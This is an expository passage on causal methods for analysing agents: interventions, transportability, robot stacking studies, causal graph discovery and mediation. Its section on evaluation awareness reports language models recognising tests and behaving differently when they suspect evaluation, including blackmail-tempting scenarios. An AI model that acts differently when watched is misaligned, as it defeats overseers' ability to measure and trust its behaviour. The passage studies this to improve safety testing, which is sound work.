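A randomised experiment does not need faithfulness. If the analyst adds lava at random, she finds that it changes the share of long runs by zero, which is the correct overall effect. She would be wrong only if she concluded that lava doesn't affect run length in any way. To find the hidden effects, she can also force the detour in every run. Lava then lowers the share of long runs from 80% to 26%.

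Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence among unrelated natural causes, but it is less strange in a system built to keep something constant. A good thermostat turns up the heating just enough to offset the cold outside, so the indoor temperature shows hardly any relation to the outdoor temperature. An agent with a strong incentive to arrive on time may offset delays in the same way. Even partial cancellation is a problem, because a statistical test on a limited sample can easily miss the small remaining effect.

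### Whether the response is typical of the agent

Even if all the assumptions so far hold, an analyst may learn little about the agent from the experiment. To explain ordinary behaviour, the analyst also has to assume that the agent's response in the altered state comes from the same mechanism as its ordinary choices. This assumption is doubtful when the altered state is unlike anything in the agent's training.

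The analyst can check this directly for the corridor agent without memory. After a grass tile, the agent wanders into the right half of the corridor without a push in about 0.9% of runs, so roughly 11,000 runs would supply 100 examples. In these examples, it should behave on any given tile just as it does after a push.

An agent with memory is harder to check, because after a push its memory no longer matches its position, and training may never have produced such a mismatch. The agent in the corridor maze still found the reward, which suggests that the mismatch did not disrupt it. If it had failed, the analyst could not have told whether it relied on its position or had a memory that the mismatch disrupted. Pushing the agent by one tile, then two, then three would help, because a sudden failure at one distance would suggest that the mismatch was the cause. The same doubt arises when an analyst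 inserts sentences into a language model's reasoning, which a later section covers.

### From the simulator to deployment

An effect measured in a simulator carries over to deployment if the mechanisms that produce it are the same in both places. The background conditions may be more or less common in deployment, as long as the analyst reweights them. Let z be a background condition that the intervention does not change, and let P* stand for probabilities in deployment. Then

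P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The simulator supplies the first factor, and deployment records supply the second. Every condition that occurs in deployment must also occur in the simulator, which is again the positivity assumption.

The pick-up room shows how much the weights can matter. Training the agent on the whole room, instead of only the south, raised its success rate by 75.5 percentage points when the reward was in the north, 48.0 in the east, 27.7 in the west and 0.2 in the south. If rewards are equally common in all four quarters, the average benefit is 38 points. It falls to 15 points in a building where 70% of the rewards are in the south and 10% are in each of the other quarters, and rises to 60 points if the 70% are in the north instead.

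Reweighting does not work if the mechanisms differ. If the real floor is slippery and the simulated one is not, all four of these figures may be wrong, and no weights will correct them. Reweighting also fails if z leaves out a condition that changes the effect and is more common in one setting than in the other. Bareinboim and colleagues list this problem, *transportability*, among the essential tasks for causal reinforcement learning.

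### A network learned from simulated cubes

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, tested whether what a robot learns in a simulator holds in reality. They wanted the robot to be able to explain why it had failed to stack one cube on another. It would learn from a simulator because stacking thousands of real cubes takes too long.

The data came from 20,000 simulated attempts to stack one cube on another, run on 500 virtual tables. For each attempt, the computer randomly chose how far the upper cube was off-centre in two directions (up to 3 cm), how high above the lower cube the gripper released it (0.4 to 10 cm) and the colours of both cubes. It then recorded whether the upper cube stayed on top. Another program divided the distances into intervals and learned a causal Bayesian network from the results. In this network, the two offsets and the height had arrows to success,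 while the colours had none.

The missing arrows make the network much easier to fill in. Five intervals for each offset and seven for the height give 175 combinations, with about 114 simulated stackings for each. Including the colours in the table, with four possible for each cube, would have given 2,800 combinations, with only about seven stackings for each.

To explain a failure, the robot starts from the combination of values in which it failed and searches outward, changing one variable at a time, until it finds a combination with a predicted success rate above 80%. The explanation is the difference between the two combinations. For a cube released 8 cm up and 2 cm too far forward, the predicted success rate was 0. Lowering the cube to between 3.2 and 4.5 cm and moving it one interval towards the centre raised the predicted rate to 85%, so the explanation was that the cube had been too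 high and too far forward.

Sometimes several explanations are equally good. A cube released 5 cm up and 1.5 cm off-centre had a 58% chance of staying on. Either lowering it by one interval or centring it would have been enough. The search returns whichever solution it reaches first.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the network on two real robots, a TIAGo with a parallel gripper and a UR3 with a suction gripper. Each robot stacked 3D-printed cubes five times at each of 36 combinations of offset and height, for a total of 180 trials. They did not adjust the network to the real results. Agreement between predicted and measured success rates was 71% for the TIAGo and 69% for the UR3.

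Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro describe the score as a normalised difference between the probabilities, so a score of 70% does not mean that 70% of the explanations were correct. If the score is one minus the average gap, the predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average. With five trials per combination, the measured rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If the results had been spread evenly over those six values, a model that always predicted 50% would also have scored 70%. The paper does not report a score for such a baseline.

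Some features of the test made it harder for the network to score well. The researchers chose combinations where they expected simulation and reality to differ most, and left out large offsets, where the cube falls off regardless. Five trials per combination also give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, chance alone would put the measured rate off by about 19 points on average. Agreement between the two robots was only 85%, so even a very good model of both could hardly have scored much higher than that.

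The largest errors were at the greater heights. On the real robots, success started to fall at a height of around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than in the simulation. The direction of the effect carried over to the real robots better than its size. The explanation "the cube was too high" is still true, but the suggested correction, a height of 3.2 to 4.5 cm, may already be too high for a real robot.

In another experiment, the TIAGo dropped a tennis ball into a plate, a bowl and a glass. The network, built from 800,000 simulated drops, scored 72%. The error was largest for the plate, perhaps because the real plate was not perfectly flat.

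Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro write that, because they chose the possible causes at random, all the relations the network detects are causal. This is reasonable for the cubes, but the simulator multiplied each container's height and width by the same random scaling factor, which the network leaves out. Height and width therefore always varied together within each type of container, and the data cannot show what would happen with a taller glass of the same width. The learning program also could not determine the direction of four links among the container's properties, and the researchers set these by hand.

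A follow-up paper, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), had the robot search for a better combination before acting. This tests the explanations, because the robot carries out the suggested change. The method reduced errors by 97% when the robot stacked one cube and by around 75% when it stacked three. For the taller stacks, the network also had to include earlier actions. A slightly off-centre second cube may count as a success at the time and still bring the tower down later, so a model of only the latest action would leave out a cause.

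### Keeping the graph and measuring the probabilities again

If the arrows carry over better than the numbers, an analyst can keep the arrows and remeasure the numbers. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) does this with a TIAGo robot that has to cross a room full of people. In the paper's graph, time and place affect how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot down, and its speed affects how quickly the battery drains.

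A program learned the graph from two simulated hours at a conference, one at a poster session and one at a buffet. The researchers then staged both events with 20 volunteers, recorded two minutes of each with the robot's sensors, and replaced the simulated probabilities with frequencies from these recordings. They estimate that learning the graph from real data would have taken about two hours of recording.

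The robot used the updated network to predict where crowds would be and planned a route around them. It reached all ten waypoints at the poster session and all nine at the buffet. An ordinary planner, which took the shortest route through the crowd, failed after three of nine and two of six. The robot's detours were longer, at 36.8 m and 30.6 m, than the ordinary planner's routes, at 21.5 m and 19.2 m.

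This is encouraging, but it covers only one route per event, and Castri and colleagues leave repeated trials to future work. In simulation, they ran 200 trials per planner in each scenario, including an airport that was not in the original training data, and the causal planner did best in every scenario.

The researchers did not learn a second graph from the real recordings, so the experiments did not directly test whether the graph was the same in simulation and reality. They cite an earlier, more limited study in which graphs learned separately in the two settings were consistent. Unlike the cube experiment's graph, this one came from recordings of a robot driving normally, not from randomised changes, so it depends on faithfulness. Time is one of the variables, but two minutes of recording cannot show how crowds vary with the time of day.

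Castri and colleagues also give an example of reweighting. Obstacles affect both the robot's speed and its battery use, so they predict battery use at a chosen speed with the formula from the T-shaped maze, adjusting for obstacles instead of the floor. For a new building, the analyst only has to use that building's overall frequency of obstacles, provided obstacles affect the robot the same way there. In simulation, this formula had a smaller error than ordinary conditioning at every obstacle rate tested, from 10% to 50%.

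They say the graph itself would have to change if people began to behave in qualitatively different ways, such as deliberately blocking the robot. Modularity would then fail outside the simulator, because people would be adapting to the robot's behaviour.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may treat a test differently from real use because it can tell them apart, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The setting (test or deployment) affects what the model reads, which affects what it infers about its situation, which may affect what it does. In a simulator, the setting is always "test", so the data include no deployment cases, just as they lacked some cells in the T-shaped maze. The analyst cannot fill this gap by randomising anything inside the test.

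Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. The model also appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic had declined to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

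Evaluation awareness can distort a randomised comparison, because the manipulation may itself make the scene look staged. Suppose that a threat makes a model misbehave in 30% of runs instead of 10%, but only if it takes the scene to be real, and that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If the model suspects a test in 60% of runs with the threat and 10% of runs without it, the measured rates are

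with the threat: 0.4 × 30% = 12%

without the threat: 0.9 × 10% = 9%

The threat appears to add 3 percentage points, but it would add 20 in deployment if the model took everything there to be real. Removing the runs in which the model mentions a test only partly corrects this estimate. If the model mentions its suspicion half of the time, the rates among the remaining runs are about 17% and 9.5%, a difference of roughly 8 points.

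This example assumes that models behave better when they suspect a test, which is the usual worry. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite at OpenAI. When six models met warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, all six behaved worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations from real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

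They then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The variable that matters may therefore be the purpose a model attributes to the test. An analyst can set this variable by stating different purposes at random, then check whether the effect she is studying stays the same. Six models are too few to establish that wrong inferences about the purpose explain the gap, and a stated purpose may not affect a model in the same way as an inferred one.

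OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The most direct check is to compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. Outside analysts rarely have such records. They can report how an effect varies with the stated purpose and the realism of the scene, but they can only guess how large it is in deployment.

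The table lists each assumption with a typical failure and a way to detect it.

| Assumption | Typical failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment | Coin toss and agent share random numbers; runs go missing | Results too clean; unequal groups | Separate seed for the coin; count every run |
| Only the named variable changes | A filter passes the prompt to another model | Unexpected differences between saved states or logs | Compare states; sham intervention |
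| Modularity | Agent learns during the test | Effect drifts with run order | Hash the weights; repeat the first batch |
| No interference | Shared notes, memory or cache | Outcome depends on the previous run | Isolate runs; vary the share treated |
| Causal Markov condition | Coarse variable or missing common cause | Correlation remains with direct causes fixed | Test each missing arrow |
| Faithfulness (only for learning graphs) | Two effects cancel | Independent overall, related within groups | Set the variable in between as well |
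| Typical response | State unlike anything in training | Sudden breakdown as the change grows | Smaller changes; naturally occurring cases |
| Same mechanisms in deployment | Simplified physics; model recognises the test | Predictions miss real results | Real trials; vary the stated purpose |

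## Deciding between rival causal graphs

In the experiments so far, the analyst started with one graph and looked for a result that would refute it. But she often has several plausible graphs, and ordinary recordings may fit all of them equally well.

### Graphs that fit the same observations

The smallest case has two variables. If X causes Y, their joint distribution is P(x) × P(y | x), and if Y causes X, it is P(y) × P(x | y). We can write any joint distribution in both ways, so no amount of recorded data favours either graph.

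Graphs are *Markov equivalent* when they imply the same independencies. The chain L → D → T from the lava room, its reverse, and the fork L ← D → T all imply only that L and T are independent once D is held fixed. But in the collider L → D ← T, L and T are independent until D is held fixed. In general, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *unshielded colliders*, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

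Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, and these fall into 11 equivalence classes. Only four of the 25 are alone in their class: the graph with no arrows and the three unshielded colliders. If the true graph is one of the other 21, even perfect observational data would leave at least two candidates.

Extra knowledge can sometimes decide between rival graphs without an experiment. A later event can't cause an earlier one, so time order settles the direction of many arrows in a rollout, though not those between events in the same time step. Assumptions about the equations can also help. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reviews methods that recover directions from observation alone if, for example, every equation is linear and the noise is not Gaussian. But there is little reason to expect a trained policy's equations to be linear.

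### Which agent is copying?

Déletang and colleagues built a gridworld in which, for this reason, an analyst can't tell by observation alone which of two agents is the leader. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and at each step both move left or right simultaneously. The leader picks a direction at random, and the other agent tries to match it and mostly succeeds.

The researchers recorded 1,000 rollouts and built two models from the same joint distribution: P(B) × P(R | B) for "blue leads" and P(R) × P(B | R) for "red leads". They gave each model a prior probability of 0.5. Then they forced the red agent to the left and observed what the blue agent did.

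| What the analyst does | What blue does | Probability that blue leads |
|---|---|---|
| Watches red go left | Goes left | 0.500 |
| Watches red go left | Goes right | 0.500 |
| Forces red left | Goes left | 0.361 |
| Forces red left | Goes right | 0.823 |

We can reproduce the last two figures almost exactly. Suppose that the imitator matches the leader 90% of the time. If blue leads, it ignores the push and goes left with probability 0.5. If red leads, blue goes left with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the probability that blue leads is

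0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 if blue goes left

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833 if blue goes right

The small differences from the published figures come from the estimated probabilities, which imply a match rate of about 89%. (According to the paper, the imitator takes a random action 10% of the time. If it chose between left and right, it would still match by luck in half of those cases, for a rate of 95%. The published figures don't fit that.)

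One push is weak evidence when blue follows and much stronger evidence when it doesn't. Each match multiplies the odds that red leads by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies the odds that blue leads by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If the analyst starts with even odds, reaching 99% certainty (odds of 99 to 1) takes eight matches in a row (1.8⁸ ≈ 110) or three mismatches in a row (5³ = 125).

Real sequences are mixed, so it is easier to add up logarithms. The target is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, and the average gain per push is

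0.9 × ln 1.8 − 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 0.37 if red leads

0.5 × ln 5 − 0.5 × ln 1.8 ≈ 0.51 if blue leads

The analyst therefore needs about 12 or 13 pushes on average if red leads and about 9 if blue leads, or slightly more because the last push usually overshoots the target. She can stop as soon as the probability passes 99%, because a posterior probability remains valid whenever she stops, provided that one of her hypotheses is true and the match rate is right. Stopping as soon as the target was reached would have been a mistake with the confidence bound on an agent's failure rate.

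The first proviso matters because two variables that vary together may also have a common cause. Both agents might be following a signal that the analyst can't see. Suppose she starts with even odds on the two original hypotheses, then pushes red ten times and blue matches it five times. She would be 99.4% sure that blue leads. But blue would behave the same way if both agents followed a hidden signal. More pushes of red can't distinguish these two cases, so she has to push blue.

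### Choosing the next intervention

An analyst can work out in advance how much a push is likely to teach her. Uncertainty about the graph is measurable as *entropy*, H, which is 1 bit for two equally likely graphs and 0 when one is certain. The *expected information gain* of an intervention is the average drop in entropy over its possible outcomes y:

H(graph) − Σ_y P(y | intervention) × H(graph | y, intervention)

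At the start of the mimic experiment, the entropy is 1 bit. After a push of red to the left, blue goes left with probability 0.7, which leaves 0.940 bits, or right with probability 0.3, which leaves 0.650. The expected gain is

1 − (0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650) ≈ 0.147 bits

The same calculation with the hidden signal as a third hypothesis shows when to switch to the other agent:

| What the analyst believes | Watch | Push red | Push blue |
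|---|---|---|---|
| Red leads or blue leads, equally likely | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Red leads, blue leads or hidden signal, equally likely | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Blue leads or hidden signal, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0.147 |

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by how much information they are expected to provide. In 2001, Kevin Murphy and, separately, Simon Tong and Daphne Koller applied the idea to causal graphs. Picking the best single experiment each time can miss pairs of experiments that are informative only in combination. It can also waste effort on parts of the graph that are irrelevant to the question being studied.

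Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, address both problems. They train a network to plan a whole sequence of interventions, and they replace "graph" in the formula with whatever the analyst wants to know. In their six-variable example, the analyst wants to know how setting X₃ to 10 would affect X₅ and X₆. A design that tries to learn the entire model intervenes on X₁ and X₂, while theirs intervenes on X₃ and X₂. In a simulator, the analyst would usually set X₃ to 10 and observe the result. The calculation is more useful when she can't perform that intervention, or when each run takes a lot of time or computation.

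A language model can also learn to choose experiments. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small one by ranking its proposed interventions by how much each improved a model of the system. With five variables, its median error was 0.61, against 1.99 for a method based on expected information. The gap between the averages is smaller (0.92 against 2.04), and there were only five training runs of one method and three of the other. ACE takes the graph as given and estimates the equations, so it is useful only after a graph has been chosen.

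### How many experiments identify a graph

With many variables, the analyst may want to know how many experiments it would take to settle every arrow. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, answer this by asking what an experiment reveals about each pair of variables:

- If it randomises exactly one of them, it shows whether that one directly causes the other.
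- If it randomises neither, it shows whether an arrow connects them, but not always which way it points.
- If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the pair.

In the worst case, each pair of variables needs two tests. The first must randomise exactly one of the two variables, and the second must randomise either neither or only the other variable. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables (when N is more than 2), and sometimes that many are necessary.

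Randomising several variables at once is far more efficient. Suppose eight variables are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one but not the other. Variable 111 is randomised in all three experiments, so they can't show whether another variable causes it. The analyst can find this out from a fourth experiment, which observes the variables without randomising any.

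In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough, and in the worst case that many are necessary.

| Variables | One randomised at a time | Up to eight at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | – | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 19 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | – | 10 |

These figures depend on the strong assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection of which cases get recorded, and that the independencies in the data match the graph perfectly, which includes faithfulness. An "experiment" here means enough runs to identify every independence without error. In the mimic corridor, two experiments are enough to decide between the graphs, one in which we only observe and one in which we push red, but the second consists of about a dozen pushes. Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as combinatorial rather than statistical, and note that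 statistical issues are critical in practice.

Another problem arises with agents, because an experiment that randomises 500 of 1,000 variables will put the agent in situations unlike anything in its training. Ten such experiments could identify a graph, but it might describe only how the agent behaves in those unfamiliar situations.

Xu and Zhang show that when hidden causes and feedback are both present, an analyst may need more experiments, and larger ones, than with feedback alone. To find a hidden common cause of two variables joined by an arrow, they compare P(Y | X = x) with P(Y | do(X = x)), as the researchers did with the pill in the T-shaped maze. Their procedure recovers every arrow and every hidden common cause, except between two variables that directly cause each other.

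The worst case may also be rare. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies interventions on randomly chosen single variables, where the goal is to recover most of the arrows rather than all of them. In random graphs with many arrows, the expected share pointing the wrong way shrinks in inverse proportion to the graph's size. In sparse graphs the expected share need not shrink, but the actual share varies less from one graph to the next as the graphs grow. These results allow hidden common causes, as long as each intervention noticeably shifts all the variables it affects and no others.

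### Learning a graph from recorded play

Many tools for explaining agents learn a causal graph from recordings, without interventions. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) presented a recent example, *CausalXRL*, at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their main test case is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and try to destroy each other.

The game state consists of 16 × 16 × 27 = 6,912 numbers, too many for a readable graph. Experts therefore choose a short list of features, such as the number of enemy barracks or of friendly "Ranged" units, which attack from a distance. For each ordered pair of features, the program fits a regression that predicts the change in one from the current level of the other, with the remaining features as controls. It then estimates the effect by comparing the predictions for a high and an average level of the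 supposed cause. If the middle 95% of the estimated effects fall on the same side of zero, it draws an arrow.

This is fast, because the number of regressions grows only with the square of the number of features. To test the graphs, the researchers used them to predict the agent's next action and compared the results with ordinary predictors:

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time to learn the graph, PC algorithm | Time, CausalXRL |
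|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 0.5 s |

The accuracy is good, but it only measures how well the model predicts recorded behaviour. In the T-shaped maze, a predictor that used the pill would have scored about 99% on agent A, even though agent A ignores the pill.

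Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried the system. Each predicted what would happen next in two game situations, once with a CausalXRL graph and once with earlier game states and SHAP values. They got all eight answers right with the graph and four of eight without it. If the 16 answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The players rated the graphs' reliability at 4.75 out of 5, but they had no experimental results to check the graphs against.

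### Do the recorded features include every confounder?

To read the arrows as causes, Zhang and colleagues assume that the features include everything that affects both variables in a pair. They justify this by saying that the features cover all relevant state variables, but the MicroRTS features are unit counts, which leave out where the units are. An enemy force close to the base could make the agent build Ranged units and also kill its workers, and the program might then draw an arrow from Ranged units to workers.

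The researchers ran into this problem, so they added the time step to the regressions. Otherwise, the program might connect features merely because they tend to change at the same stage of a game. The time step only partly corrects for this, because one game may reach a given stage much sooner than another.

A less obvious omission is the current level of the outcome itself, which the regressions also leave out. Suppose that blue's Ranged units have no effect on red's "Heavy" units, and that each Heavy unit has a 10% chance of being lost at every step for other reasons. Red has two Heavy units in 80% of the states in which blue has a Ranged unit, because blue builds them in response, and in 20% of the other states. Otherwise red has none. The average change in the number of Heavy units is then

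with a Ranged unit: 0.8 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.16

without one: 0.2 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.04

Unless the number of Heavy units can be inferred from another feature, the regression estimates an effect of −0.12 when the true effect is zero. Controlling for that number would reduce the estimate to zero. The paper's main worked example includes an arrow from blue Ranged to red Heavy units. The arrow may well be correct, since Ranged units do attack Heavy ones, but this method could have produced it even if there were no effect.

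The rules of the game provide another check. Bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavy units, so a graph should include both arrows. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the arrows from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavy units appear at a 90% threshold but vanish at 95%, the program's default. Perhaps nearly every recorded state contains a base, leaving few states without one for comparison. At 99%, the program also drops the two arrows between blue's Heavy and Ranged units, which one of the players first found confusing but later accepted as a trade-off.

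The method would fail on Agent A whatever the experts put on their list. If they left out the floor, the program would identify the pill as the cause, and if they included it, the two cells for mismatched mazes would still be empty.

MicroRTS is a simulator, so an analyst could test any of these arrows directly. She could add a Ranged unit in a random half of the runs and compare the change in Heavy units with the prediction. The paper describes one simulated intervention of this kind, in which an extra Heavy unit destroyed an enemy one, but this one success is little evidence for the other arrows. Without such tests, a graph learned from replays is best treated as a list of hypotheses, and learning it quickly is an advantage for that purpose.

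### Recovering an agent's model of its world

Besides learning how the world affects an agent's choices, an analyst can use the same reasoning in reverse to find out from those choices what the agent has learned about cause and effect in the world.

Suppose a third agent watches the mimic corridor and bets on which way blue will step, winning one point if it is right. In this corridor red leads, and the analyst announces that she will force red to the left. Blue will then go left with probability 0.9, so a good bettor chooses left. Next she announces that she will also force blue to the right with probability q. A bet on left now wins with probability (1 − q) × 0.9, which drops below one half when q passes 0.444. If the bettor switches at that point, the analyst can calculate the probability behind its choice:

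0.5 / (1 − 0.444) ≈ 0.9

If blue led instead, the probability would start at 0.5, and the bettor would switch as soon as q was above zero. An analyst who sees only the bets can therefore use the switching point to tell which way the arrow runs.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a general version of this. If an agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of interventions, its choices determine the complete causal Bayesian network over all the variables that affect its payoff, including variables it can't observe. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its choices determine an approximate network, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. For example, a bettor that gives up at most 0.05 points per bet could switch anywhere between q = 0.417 and q = 0.472, so the analyst's estimate would lie between 0.86 and 0.95. The approximate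 network may also omit very weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good choices after such interventions.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. A bet satisfies this, but a step in the lava room does not. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this condition.
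- The analyst must know the payoff, which for a trained agent may differ from its training reward.
- The best choice must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The agent must do well under every *local intervention*, one that changes a variable by a fixed rule regardless of the others, and under every random mixture of these. This applies to all the variables in the environment.
- The environment must not be a rare coincidence, such as one in which a variable changes only the spread of the payoffs and never their average.

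No real agent is likely to meet the fourth condition in full. The environments in the paper's experiments had just two hidden yes-or-no variables. An agent that copes with fewer changes should still reveal part of the network, but we can't tell from the theorem which part.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) remove the first condition and vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. For example, the mouse on the icy floor ends up where it intended 75% of the time. To learn this probability, the analyst lets the mouse choose between two goals. It can step left first and then have at most k of its next n moves succeed, or step right first and then have more than k succeed. Its first step shows which goal it finds easier. As the analyst raises k, a competent mouse switches from the second goal to the first when k is around 75% of n, so the analyst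 learns the probability without changing the ice.

For an agent whose success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible on goals with up to n stages, the error in a recovered probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.09 for 50 stages and 0.03 for 500. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about these probabilities, because the agent can be optimal without knowing them. The proof assumes that the agent never randomises and that its environment is finite, unchanging and fully observed, with every state reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half.

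In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities that describe how the environment actually behaves. The average error was low, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. A competent agent must have learned this behaviour in some form, but this doesn't show that it consults a model of the environment when it plans. To recover the agent's own beliefs, including false ones, the analyst has to assume instead that it chooses nearly optimally according to those beliefs.

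Coping with new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. In the mimic corridor, both agents move in the same time step, and the probabilities of their joint moves are the same whichever one leads. An agent could therefore pursue any goal that depends on where the two end up without knowing who is copying whom. That knowledge would matter only if somebody started pushing them.

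## Tracing the path from a cause to a choice

In a correct graph, a cause may reach an effect along several paths. In the made-up example of effects that cancel, lava lengthened runs by causing detours and shortened them by making the agent hurry, so it had no overall effect. To explain this, the analyst has to measure the effect along each path separately. Statisticians call this *mediation analysis*, because it measures how much of an effect passes through a mediator, such as the detour.

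### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

Here x₁ means giving the drug and x₀ means withholding it. Z(x₁) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes when given the drug, and Y(x₁, z) is the patient's outcome with the drug and an amount z of aspirin. E is the average over all patients.

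| Effect | Formula | What happens to the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(x₁, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))] | They get the drug and take as much aspirin as they like |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(x₁, z)] − E[Y(x₀, z)] | They get the drug, and everyone takes the same amount z of aspirin |
| Natural direct | E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))] | They get the drug, but each takes the aspirin they would have taken without it |
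| Natural indirect | E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))] | They don't get the drug, but each takes the aspirin they would have taken with it |

The natural and controlled direct effects can be very different. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug this patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, the controlled direct effect is a full recovery. A controlled indirect effect can't be defined, because holding a variable fixed cannot disable the direct path from drug to disease.

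*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect. It is hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the drug. In a simulator, the analyst can run the agent without the change and record the mediator, then reset the run with the same seed, make the change and force the mediator to its recorded value.

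She can even do without paired runs if she randomises the cause and nothing else affects both the mediator and the outcome. Then

NDE = Σ_z [E(Y | x₁, z) − E(Y | x₀, z)] × P(z | x₀)

NIE = Σ_z E(Y | x₀, z) × [P(z | x₁) − P(z | x₀)]

where NDE and NIE are the natural direct and indirect effects. In a linear model, they add up to the total effect. In general, the total effect of going from x₀ to x₁ is the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from x₁ to x₀.

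### A key, a door and a reward

Déletang and colleagues studied a mediator in the last of their six gridworlds. A room contains a key and a door that starts either open or closed, and the reward is behind the door. An agent needs the key only if the door is closed. They trained two agents, different from those in the T-shaped maze. Agent A trained on both kinds of room, and agent B only on rooms with a closed door. They wanted to know whether a closed door affects the reward by influencing whether the agent picks up the key.

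In the causal graph, D is the state of the door, K is whether the agent picks up the key, and R is whether it gets the reward. The arrows are D → K, K → R and D → R.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the reward, door closed | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Gets the reward, door open | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Picks up the key, door closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Picks up the key, door open | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| Gets the reward when made to pick up the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
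| Gets the reward when kept from the key | 0.497 | 0.334 |

Déletang and colleagues chain the two links together. They take the probability that the agent picks up the key for a given door state and combine it with the success rates with and without the key. For agent A, this gives

closed: 0.998 × 0.979 + 0.002 × 0.497 = 0.978

open: 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744

The difference, about 0.234, is their estimate of the effect along the path D → K → R. For agent B the estimate is about 0.001, because B fetches the key whether or not it needs it. They conclude that only agent A uses the path.

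This conclusion is right, but the 0.234 is hard to interpret. Closing the door lowers agent A's success rate slightly, by 0.035. The calculation also uses success rates, 0.979 and 0.497, that are averages over open and closed doors. The door still varies when an analyst forces the agent to take or leave the key, and it affects the reward directly.

### The same calculation with the door held fixed

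The paper doesn't report success rates for each combination of door and key, but we can calculate them from its table on three assumptions:

- The door starts open in half of the runs.
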